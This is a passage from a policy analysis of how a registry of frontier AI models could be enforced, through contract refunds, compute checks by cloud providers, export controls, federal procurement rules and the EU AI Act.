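Under the builders' rule, the insurer could sign the contract knowing that the model was unregistered, use it for 18 months and then demand its money back. Section 7031 has no exception for a customer who knew. The chance of a full refund on an unregistered model would undermine any duty on buyers to check registration.

US securities law rarely lets a buyer's own fault defeat a claim for a refund on unregistered securities. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988), the buyer must bear about as much responsibility for the violation as the seller, and denying the refund must not seriously weaken enforcement. The buyer's knowledge that the securities were unregistered is not enough to defeat the claim.

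That leniency makes sense for small investors. A business buying a frontier model can search a public list in a few minutes, so an AI law could reasonably be stricter and deny a refund to any business that knew the model was unregistered or didn't check. But the developer would then keep the money, which would weaken the deterrent. The legislature could require the developer to pay the money to the state instead, though an official would then have to bring the claim.

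### Filings that come late

*Cevern* shows how severe a strict rule can be. The contractor had met every licence requirement except paying the fee. It signed the contract on 27 August 1990, accepted $7,000 four days later and received its licence on 5 September. Local regulations barred unlicensed contractors from taking payment before finishing a job. The court made the contractor repay $14,000, half of which it had received after getting the licence, and rejected its claim for a further $10,295.61.

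The majority argued that complying is easy for a qualified contractor and that exceptions would tempt dishonest ones. Judge Ruiz, dissenting, replied that the contractor had already satisfied every rule that protected the customers, so the customers gained a windfall from a lapse that hadn't harmed them. The regulations had their own penalties for late payment of the fee. Ruiz also relied on section 197 of the *Restatement*, which lets a party recover the value of its work if the loss would otherwise be out of proportion to the breach.

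In a similar California dispute described by IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, the steel contractor MW Erectors began work 18 days before it was licensed. If the developer were unregistered for the first 18 days of the insurer's contract, its entire $40 million would be at risk under California's rule, compared with a fine of $18,000 at New York's daily rate.

Courts have sometimes softened such rules through the doctrine of substantial compliance, which excuses a party that met the purpose of a requirement but missed a formality. According to the Supreme Court of California, the state's legislature narrowed this doctrine for contractors. It now excuses only a contractor that held a licence before the work began, acted reasonably and in good faith to keep it, and corrected the lapse promptly on learning of it.

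That exception would suit a developer that missed one of the twice-yearly confirmations McKernon and colleagues propose, but it would not help a company that registers its first model a week late, which is likely to be a common mistake when a registry is new. To cover that case, the law could add a cure period that lets a developer keep all its contract rights if it registers within, say, 30 days of the deadline and has not concealed the model. The period shouldn't start on the day the regulator finds the model, because a developer could then safely wait to be found.

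For longer delays, the developer could lose payment only for the days on which the model was unregistered. On a two-year, $40 million contract, it would lose just under $1 million for 18 unregistered days. The majority in *Cevern* disliked dividing contracts by date because it invites arguments over how much work was done before and after the licence arrived. The parties in that case disagreed over whether the contractor had dug a ditch or built a wall before it was licensed. Dividing a bill for access to a model would be much easier because the developer's servers can record the date of every request.

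### Registration as a way to earn protection

A government could also reward registration. Scholars have developed this idea for AI agents, systems that carry out general instructions by taking actions such as placing orders or signing contracts. If an agent orders goods and nobody pays, the supplier may not know whom to sue. Hadfield compares this with company law, under which a creditor can look up where to serve legal papers without tracing the shareholders. A registry could tie each agent to a responsible person or business. If legislatures went further and made agents legal persons, a registered agent could sue and be sued in its own name, though it would need assets or insurance to pay any judgment.

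*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a legal status and protections, with limited liability as the incentive to register voluntarily. The standard entry would record the agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, according to the summary in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). Full registration requires a surety bond, which is money set aside to meet claims, and an agreed way to settle disputes. Courts could "pierce the veil" and hold the people behind an agent liable despite the protection.

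Other proposals offer different rewards for registration. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose registered "A-corps" for agents, with limited liability for their owners. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill, would require large online platforms to let registered agents work on them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), in AI Frontiers, suggest a voluntary registry of agent profiles that needs no new legislation. Anyone dealing with an agent could ignore its identity when little was at stake and ask for more information when the risk was higher.

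None of these schemes was designed to register frontier models, and their reward is harder to apply to developers than their penalty. An agent has no legal standing of its own, so registration can give it something new, but a model's developer is normally a company that can already sign contracts, go to court and shield its shareholders from its debts. If the only reward were the right to collect payment, the scheme would be essentially the same as the builders' rule. A legislature would have to offer something more, such as a cap on damages or a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

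Rewards of that kind would handle two of the difficulties well. The contract would stay valid, so a buyer who knew that a model was unregistered couldn't get a refund. A developer that registered 18 days late would lose the protection only for those 18 days. But a cap on damages would leave less money for injured people, including patients and bystanders who never chose the model. The developer would get the cap by filing a form that nobody assessed for safety. Werbach's bond would at least guarantee some money for claims. The reward would also mean little to a foreign developer that doesn't expect anyone to sue it successfully, and an order to repay wouldn't reach that developer either.

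## The case for making cloud providers check registration

A foreign developer with no assets in the United States can ignore an American court, but it may still rent its chips from an American company. That company could ask for a registration number before giving the developer access, and could cut off access later. Requiring cloud providers to check registration can therefore also reach developers that keep their models for internal use or give them away.

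The idea comes from banking, where the law requires banks to verify who their customers are before serving them and to look harder at those who seem risky. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out the computing power behind frontier models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) worked out in more detail what such companies could do for a regulator.

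### Few suppliers and few customers

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, usually connected in one place, and few companies can supply them. Egan and Heim mention Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle, and they expected their scheme to cover only a handful of models at first. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks regulators can concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide. Belfield compares AI with nuclear technology, where each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

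By supervising five providers, a regulator can indirectly reach all the developers that rent from them, including some it has never heard of. The providers can use their billing records to identify the few customers who use enough computing power to matter, and leave the rest alone. This should keep the cost far below that of the banking rules, which require banks to check millions of customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

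The number of chips involved follows from the threshold. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40% of its rated speed. Reaching the threshold therefore takes

**10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days**

or some 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure, about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of rated speed, which comes to 5.4 million chip-days. That looks too high. At 34%, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second and the total is 3.4 million chip-days.

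Newer chips need less time. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a rated speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The table assumes throughout that chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

| Chip | Useful operations a second | Chip-days to reach 10^26 | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
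| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 1.3 million | 13,000 |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | 640,000 | 6,400 |

Many more companies can supply 6,400 chips than 29,000, so if the threshold stays fixed, each generation of chips increases the number of providers a regulator has to supervise. The largest training runs will probably stay with a few suppliers, since developers tend to use better chips to train bigger models.

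### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles.

- **Securers** protect the models and data on their machines from theft. Heim and colleagues think that good providers can stop opportunistic attackers, but not the hacking groups that states employ.
- **Record keepers** store information about who used how much computing power. Providers already collect most of it in order to send bills.
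- **Verifiers** actively check what a customer tells them, such as its identity or the amount of computing power it has used for training.
- **Enforcers** refuse, slow down or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

A registration check mainly involves record-keeping, verification and enforcement. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider might only report a violation it discovers, or it might cut off a customer over something the police found. They also distinguish keeping a record from sending it to the government, which a provider might do only when a regulator or court asks.

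They consider most of this feasible with existing tools. Providers already close customers' accounts, and identifying customers should be manageable because so few are large enough to matter.

### How a registration check extends the idea

Egan and Heim's scheme would check customers in general, and a customer could pass without having registered a model. The provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, tax number and directors' names, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or otherwise controlled it. The customer would say broadly what the computing power was for. The provider would report to the government any customer that fitted a "high-risk" profile, for instance because it had strong links to a country of concern or couldn't explain where its money came from. Egan and Heim add that providers could later use the same checks to confirm that customers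 were following other AI rules.

Heim and colleagues propose something much closer to a registration check. They suggest that the law could make a provider withhold computing power until the developer proves it has notified the government of a training run above the threshold. A registration check adds only a registration number and a registry where the provider can look it up. The lookup matters because a developer could forge a letter of proof.

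In the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed, however, a developer registers a model before releasing it, which may be months after training began. An honest developer could therefore have no registration number to show when it orders its chips. A legislature could create a provisional number, which the developer would get by filing its name, its provider and the planned amount of training compute, and the developer would complete the entry before release. Developers would have to reveal their plans earlier, and some would object. A simpler version would have the provider check only that the company is registered, which New York requires of large developers, and leave checks on individual models to sellers and buyers.

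### The check, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to rent 29,000 H100s for 100 days in a country that issues provisional numbers. The provider might proceed as follows.

1. **Measure the order.** The provider multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the contract. This order reaches 10^26 operations, so the check begins before training does.
2. **Ask for the number.** The developer gives its provisional number or declares that it won't train any model above the threshold.
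3. **Query the registry.** The registry replies that the number is valid, suspended or unknown, and gives the name of the company that holds it.
4. **Match the company.** The provider compares that name with the company that signed the contract and the one that pays the bill.
5. **Keep a record.** The provider stores the number, the reply, the date and the chip-hours used.
6. **Refuse or report.** If the number is missing or belongs to someone else, the provider asks for an explanation, and then refuses to start or informs the regulator.

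Some customers start with a small order and add to it later, so Egan and Heim recommend warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reaches the threshold before passing the checks, the provider would end its access. They expect this to be rare, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team, and most customers will use either far more than the threshold or far less.

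Crossing the threshold doesn't prove that a customer has trained a frontier model. Egan and Heim point out that developers also use computing power on experiments, so the total may be two to four times what the final training run needs. A customer that has used 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. Or it may have trained several small models, or none. The declaration in step 2 covers these cases, and the provider can compare it with the customer's pattern of use.

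Step 4 will be difficult even with honest customers, because a large company may sign the contract through a subsidiary. The registry entry could list the subsidiaries allowed to buy computing power for the developer. Dishonest customers may use a shell company, or rent from a middleman who rents from the provider. Egan and Heim propose that providers identify the customer's owners and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer sublets its chips to.

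#### What a refusal costs

At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour for each chip, the whole run costs about $139 million. A developer that can't start without a registration number will register, since registering cost only $2 million in the earlier example. But if the provider asks for the number on day 80 and then cuts the developer off, about $111 million of computing power may be wasted. A sensible law would have the provider check when it signs the contract. The law could give customers that cross the threshold later two weeks to register before the provider has to act.

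Providers have a financial incentive to serve unregistered customers. If the provider makes a 30% profit on this contract, refusing it costs about $42 million. With a 10% chance that a regulator notices, the fine for serving the customer anyway would have to exceed $420 million to make refusal worthwhile. The provider usually won't face this choice, because most customers will register, but it will when a customer can't, perhaps because the government has suspended it. Heim and colleagues accept that providers would need supervision too, including spot checks and possibly licences.

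#### Splitting the work between providers

A developer could also rent from several providers and stay below the threshold at each one. Heim and colleagues think this would be impractical. If the threshold is just above existing models, and each new generation needs about ten times as much training compute as the last, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. This argument is convincing for a model trained with 10^27 operations, but a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need only three providers, and the developer could use them one after another.

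Heim and colleagues recommend that providers monitor how fast each customer uses computing power as well as the total. A customer that rents 29,000 chips for 40 days reaches only 40% of the threshold, but few customers need that many connected chips for anything except training a large model. Providers could also share information about their customers, although Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this. It might be easier for each provider to report its largest customers' totals to the registry, which could add them up without revealing one provider's business to another.

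### Hosting and selling finished models

A cloud provider may handle the model again after training, because many developers serve their customers from rented machines and large cloud companies sell other developers' models through their own catalogues.

A cloud provider is a seller when it offers models through its catalogue. It chooses the models, knows their names and bills for their use, so a ban on selling unregistered models would apply to it as it would to any other reseller. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider.

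Hosting is harder to check because the provider doesn't normally see which model its customer is running, even though the model should have a full registration number by then. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't currently act against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, so it can only close the account.

Cloud providers can't identify the model from the amount of computing power used either. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example produces 20,000 letters a day, at 2,000 tokens each, using a model with 10^12 active parameters. That takes 8 × 10^19 operations a day, so the hospital would need about 3,400 years to reach 10^26.

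A law on hosting would have to rely on declarations from customers. It could require a customer that offers a general-purpose model to the public from rented machines to give its host the model's registration number or state that the model is below the threshold. The host would look up the number and keep a record. If the government suspended a model and the developer refused to stop offering it, the government could then contact the host. A host inside the country can close the account even if the developer is abroad.

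### What the United States has tried

The US government has never made cloud providers check whether a developer is registered, but it has come close several times. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, developers were to report their own training runs above 10^26 operations. Companies with very large computing clusters were to report the clusters' locations and computing power, and cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained frontier models. According to Heim and colleagues, the order did not specify how the government would verify developers' reports.

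The reporting threshold for clusters was high, at 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. A company could have used 29,000 H100s to train a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days without reporting the cluster.

The cloud duty covered only foreigners because it rested on the president's emergency powers over transactions with foreign persons. For American companies, the order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. Heim and colleagues doubted that the Act could support continuing oversight at home and thought Congress would probably have to pass new legislation.

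#### The two proposed rules

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the cloud duty. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the rule would have required US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, refuse accounts to anyone they couldn't verify, keep the records for two years, and certify their compliance every year. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer's training of a large model that someone could use for cyberattacks, even if they realised this only after training had begun.

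The proposal would have made US providers responsible for their foreign resellers. If a reseller didn't fix a known problem within 30 days, the provider would have had to drop it. The Commerce Secretary could also have barred particular customers or whole countries, but only over cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues note that the identity checks would have covered every foreign customer of these services, however small, and that critics thought the checks were bad for privacy and of little use against hackers.

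In September 2024 the department proposed another rule, which would have required developers of the largest models and owners of the largest clusters to report to it every quarter. This would have been the nearest federal equivalent to a registry, but it would not have required cloud providers to check their customers' reports.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the quarterly reports. The proposal on foreign customers also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which directed the department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The department could in principle still finish that part. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the proposal as not enacted, and neither rule appears to have become final since.

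#### Export controls since 2025

Interest in checking cloud customers has since moved to export controls. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. In January, a new rule made know-your-customer checks a condition of some licences to ship chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient has to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. In June, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The bill does not appear to have become law.

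A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said it was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

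The new threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, which would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule is much more sensitive than a frontier threshold, but it depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on whether the customer has registered a model. An American developer can rent 29,000 chips without anyone having to ask about registration. Still, data centres that want to comply will have to learn who owns their customers and measure how much capacity each one gets, and a registration check would need the same information.

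### Developers that own their data centres

The most serious objection is that some of the largest developers train on their own machines, so they have no outside provider to check them. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Meta supplies most of its own computing power. Others rent computing power from companies with a stake in their success. In 2024 Heim and colleagues pointed to the financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, and warned that such partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports.

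Both papers propose extending the duty to computing power that a company uses itself. Heim and colleagues say that a technology company shouldn't avoid the duty by calling its use "internal provision". Egan and Heim think the president would probably need to issue a new order to cover internal use. But requiring a company to check its own registration adds little to the duty it already has as a developer. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest a whistleblower scheme, direct inspections and a register of chip sales.

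Chip sellers could check registration instead. Belfield would make access to the latest chips depend on compliance with the rules for frontier models, so Nvidia might have to see a registration number before delivering 29,000 chips to a developer. But this check would work only once, before delivery. Egan and Heim observe that a government can't take back a chip after export, whereas a cloud provider can cut off access at any time. Chips sold domestically can't be taken back either, so the buyer could train unregistered models on them for years. Google also designs its own AI chips, so no independent chip seller could check whether it had registered its models.

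Checks by cloud providers miss companies that train models on their own chips, but a regulator can usually find those companies without the checks. A company that can afford tens of thousands of chips and a building to put them in, such as Google, is usually well known. The checks are more useful for developers that the regulator doesn't already know, which are more likely to rent.

### Customer confidentiality

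Cloud companies can check registration without looking at their customers' data, which they promise not to do and developers would not want. The provider needs the type and number of chips, the hours of use and the legal names of the customer and its owners, most of which it already has for billing. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often collected more technical information than this to keep their services running well.

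Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, so a customer that has to explain why it needs 29,000 chips may be telling a competitor what it plans to release next year. The order itself reveals a good deal, but the registration check needn't reveal more. The registry could give the cloud provider only the company's name and the status of its registration number, and the developer could send any explanation straight to the regulator.

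Egan and Heim would have providers ask for the owners' home addresses and government identification numbers, which is more intrusive. This seems acceptable for a few very large customers, but would be hard to defend for everyone who rents a server.

### Foreign clouds

A developer could avoid the check by renting computing power in a country that doesn't require one. Training is easy to move abroad because it doesn't involve responding quickly to users. Heim and colleagues worry that strict rules in one country would drive both honest customers and the riskiest projects elsewhere.

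For now, the United States could reach much of the market alone. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run, and say that US companies own most of them. Far fewer could train a model above today's threshold in a reasonable time. A 10-megawatt site has room for about 7,000 H100 chips, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of servers and cooling, and would need more than 400 days to perform 10^26 operations.

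An American-owned data centre in Europe also has to obey European privacy law, and European courts have struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government when it is a US ally, and that government would then share some information with Washington. Trust between rival countries is much harder to establish. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law obliges companies to help with intelligence work, and that the US government made Microsoft give it access to more than 42,000 accounts in 2022.

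A longer-term proposal is a club of countries with similar rules. Only members could buy advanced chips, much as access to US banks depends on a country's efforts against money laundering. The threat of losing access to chips would work only while the US and its allies led in making them, and American chip companies would lose sales if it were carried out. If a developer trains a model abroad without registering, a ban on selling unregistered models can still keep it off the domestic market.

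### Changes after training

The check works best during the long first stage of training, when a developer uses thousands of chips for weeks. Heim and colleagues call this an especially practical stage to monitor. Developers later refine the model with less computing power, sometimes with another provider.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations at one provider and refines it with 5 × 10^24 at another. The total, 1.03 × 10^26, is above the threshold. The first provider would have sent a warning at 80% but had no reason to refuse service. The second has seen only 5% of the threshold, so it has no reason to ask about registration. A provider also sees only part of the total when a company downloads another developer's open-weight model and refines it on rented chips.

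Reports to the registry would catch the first case only if every provider included customers at 5% of the threshold. That would also cover many businesses that will never train a frontier model. A legislature could instead require providers to ask any customer that rents more than, say, 1,000 chips whether it is modifying an existing model and, if so, what that model's registration number is. Customers could lie, but a regulator could then prosecute them for making a false statement.

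## The case for barring unregistered models from government contracts

A duty on cloud providers, a ban on sale and a bar on suing all need new legislation, but a government has more freedom to decide what it buys. Its agencies could refuse to buy a frontier model, or any product built on one, unless the developer had registered the model. This rule would put one part of the ban that Hadfield and colleagues proposed into effect before the rest.

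The main attraction of using procurement rules is speed. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, published a first draft of a contract clause on AI on 6 March 2026 and made the final version mandatory for new contracts from 19 October, seven and a half months later. It did so by issuing the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its contract rules that takes effect before going through formal rulemaking. Such a change stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, according to a memorandum from the agency's senior procurement executive, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). GSA moved even faster after President Trump issued an order on contractors' diversity programmes on 26 March 2026, turning it into a contract clause in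 April.

The government also has staff who already enforce procurement rules. Contracting officers read bids, auditors check invoices, and the Justice Department prosecutes contractors for fraud.

### From the invitation to bid to debarment

Suppose a federal registry exists and the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to buy a $10 million program that drafts discharge letters. The software company that sells the program would be the prime contractor, and the developer of the model inside it would be one of the company's suppliers.

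The registration requirement would first appear in the solicitation, the document that invites bids. Bidders would have to give a valid registration number for every frontier model in the product, and the contracting officer would reject a bid without one. Federal law allows conditions that restrict competition only where the agency needs them or a statute authorises them, so the department would have to give a reason, such as wanting to know who made the model and whether the government has suspended it.

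Bidders already face a similar condition. A company must register in SAM.gov, the government's database of contractors, before it can win most federal contracts. It files its name, address and ownership, makes a long series of standard statements about itself, receives a 12-character identifier and renews the entry every year. Registration is free, and contracting officers routinely check the database. Until November 2024, a bidder whose registration lapsed for a few days between bid and award could lose the contract. Regulators now require registration on both dates but not in between. According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026), a June 2026 proposal would restructure how contractors file this information, to their benefit.

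A SAM.gov entry identifies the software company but not the model inside its program. The company would therefore have to certify (formally state to the government) that the developer had registered the model. As Koses notes, GSA's rules forbid adding a certification unless a particular federal statute allows it. The statute allows one only if another law imposes it or the head of the agency approves a written justification.

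The software company would then copy the requirement into its own contracts with the reseller and the developer, which procurement lawyers call a flow-down. This works only if each company in the chain agrees. A large developer that sells to everyone on the same standard terms may refuse to sign special terms for a small customer. Registration has an advantage over most contract conditions because the software company can look up the model's registration number on a public list even if the developer signs nothing.

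#### False certifications

The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per claim. The Act treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so a company that certified a registration number without looking it up would run a serious risk of liability. A developer that supplied a false number could also be liable for causing the false claim.

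If the department had paid the full $10 million and a court counted all of it as loss, the software company would owe $30 million. A 5% chance of that judgment has an expected cost of $1.5 million, while a lookup might take $50 of staff time. But the court might find a much smaller loss, since the hospitals received a program that worked. The Supreme Court also held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the falsehood must matter to the government's decision to pay. If the department kept paying after learning that the model was unregistered, the company would have a strong defence.

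Private whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep 15% to 30% of the proceeds. This could help because buyers can't see how much compute went into a model, while an engineer at the developer knows and would have a financial reason to come forward.

#### Suspension and debarment

Debarment excludes a company from contracts across the federal executive branch, generally for up to three years. Suspension excludes it temporarily, usually during an investigation. Under the procedure in Koses's memorandum, a company has 30 days to answer a notice of proposed debarment and can ask to present its case. GSA must then schedule the presentation within 20 days. If the parties dispute important facts, an official holds a hearing with witnesses and decides which account is more likely to be true.

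A contracting officer can't reach the same result informally. Koses tells officers not to reject a company repeatedly over the same past performance, because that could amount to debarment without the procedure. Debarment is meant for serious misconduct, so a developer that had filed late would probably never face it, though one that had invented a registration number might.

### Section 889 and the cost of checking

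The closest working example is section 889 of the defence authorisation act that Congress passed in 2018. It names five Chinese makers of telecoms and surveillance equipment, including Huawei and Hikvision. Agencies have been barred from buying the covered equipment since August 2019. Since August 2020, they also may not sign a contract with a company that uses it as a substantial part of any system, even in work unrelated to the contract.

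Bidders must state whether they sell or use the banned equipment. Before answering about their own use, they must make a "reasonable inquiry", which covers only information they already hold and doesn't require an audit. A contractor that later finds banned equipment must report it within one business day. Subcontractors are also barred from selling the equipment, but only the prime contractor is barred from using it.

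Even so, the government expected the ban on use to cost contractors more than $10 billion in its first year, largely because every contractor had to find out what equipment was in its offices and networks. In a 2023 audit, GSA's inspector general found that sellers were still offering banned equipment through GSA's catalogue contracts and that the agency had relied too heavily on the sellers' own statements. Some of the named manufacturers' cameras are also sold under other companies' brands, so buyers can miss them.

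A registration rule modelled on section 889's ban on purchases would cover only models in products that agencies buy. Complying with it should cost much less than complying with section 889, because there are few frontier models and a seller usually knows which one it uses. A rule modelled on the ban on use would forbid contractors to run unregistered models anywhere in their business. A developer that didn't register would then risk losing far more sales, since federal contractors include many of the largest American companies. But each contractor would have to list the models in all the software it uses, including software whose makers change models without telling anyone.

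### GSA's AI clause

GSA's clause of October 2026 is the most detailed set of federal contract terms on AI. It is meant to protect government data that passes through large language models, the models behind chatbots. GSA (2026) published the June draft for comment because it considered the subject complex, and it received over 75 comments.

GSA narrowed the clause between March and October. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered any AI that a contractor supplied or used in performing a contract, and banned foreign AI, including individual components. The June version covered only language models that processed government data, and directed contractors to "maximize the use of" models under American jurisdiction (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). In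 October, GSA confined the clause to cases where the government is buying AI (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A contractor's internal tools now fall outside it unless the government gets access to them or the contracting officer decides otherwise.

| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI supplied or used under a GSA contract | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common software | Language models in products the government buys, where they are a material feature |
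| Companies bound | Prime contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Prime contractor, and subcontractors that handle government data |
| Factual and neutral answers | "Commercial efforts" to meet a list of principles | A duty to "ensure" that the model meets them | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |

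#### What contractors now have to do

The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists the contractor's main duties. The contractor must use its best efforts to vet the subcontractors it chooses and must report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. It must also use its subcontracts, its subcontractors' written attestations and a record of its own checks to show that it is complying. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

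When a contractor identifies a change that makes a model materially less truthful or weakens its safeguards, it also has seven days to report it. The government may therefore learn of the change only after it has happened, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one alongside the old, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. When an outside developer decides to retire the model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days and do its best to provide the successor.

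The government can run its own automated tests on the system and stop using a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. This gives the government something close to Hadfield's "off-switch" for its own use, without any registration.

#### Disclosure of models

The March draft would have required a contractor to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system it used to perform the work and whether anyone had modified the system to comply with foreign or commercial rules. The June draft, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), would have required a list of all the language models and the companies behind them within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract set another date. It would also have required 30 days' notice before a contractor added or replaced a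 model.

The October clause requires the contractor to make available a summary of "model routing decisions", meaning which model handled a request, to the extent that the system makes and records them. Zava adds that the government can retrieve this summary through an API. For the hospital program that switches between models to save money, the summary would show which registration numbers to check.

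None of this amounts to registration. The contractor reports to one agency about one contract, and GSA keeps no central registry of models that other buyers can search. The duties depend on whether government data passes through a model, not on its training compute, so they can apply to a small model but not to a frontier model that no agency buys. A developer's failure to file with any government also does not make its model ineligible. GSA could still add a registration check without much redesign, because the clause already provides for attestations, a flow-down and prompt notice of violations. The contractor would only have to supply a registration number as well.

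#### Open models

The October clause distinguishes three kinds of open AI. The developer of a "fully open model" has published its design, parameters, code and training data. An "open-weight model" comes with its parameters but not its training code and data. An "open-LLM component" is open-source software within a larger system. Will reports that a prime contractor must pass down the foreign-control requirements for open-weight models, but not for fully open models or open-LLM components. Most well-known downloadable models, including Meta's Llama, are released without their full training data, so they count as open-weight.

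The exception answers a complaint that Will (2026) describes in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The chipmaker Nvidia objected that a publisher of open models, which never deals with the government or sees its data, could not accept duties passed down from a contractor. The clause would have kept open models out of federal contracts. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, also objected, calling it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control.

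Both objections are strong against a duty to guarantee how a model behaves, but much weaker against a duty to check whether its developer has registered it. Palantir could check this for any model on its platform. The remaining difficulty is an open-weight model whose developer has never registered it and doesn't care about selling to the American government. Agencies would have to give up a free and possibly good model because of a missing registration that its user can't fix. A procurement rule could let the contractor file whatever missing information is known, though the contractor could seldom report how much compute was used in training.

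### Public bodies in the EU

The EU already has a law of this kind. Under Article 26(8) of the AI Act, a public authority that finds that a high-risk AI system it plans to use is missing from the EU database must not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. The rule covers use as well as purchase, so it would also apply to a city that got a system for free.

The ban has limited reach, though. The database covers AI systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education and welfare decisions. It does not cover a general-purpose model merely because the model is large, so an authority could buy a frontier model for drafting letters without checking the database. The ban applies when an authority "finds" that a system is unregistered, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers an authority that never checks. However, authorities must register their own use of listed systems and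 would normally notice a missing entry then. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can face fines under the Act.

The rule has not yet been tested in practice. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems with the listed purposes, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027.

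### What the sales are worth to developers

Government sales are a small part of the largest developers' business. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Even if OpenAI received the full $200 million in one year, that would be 0.4% of its annualised revenue. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, which suggests that they cared more about getting agencies to use their products than about the immediate income.

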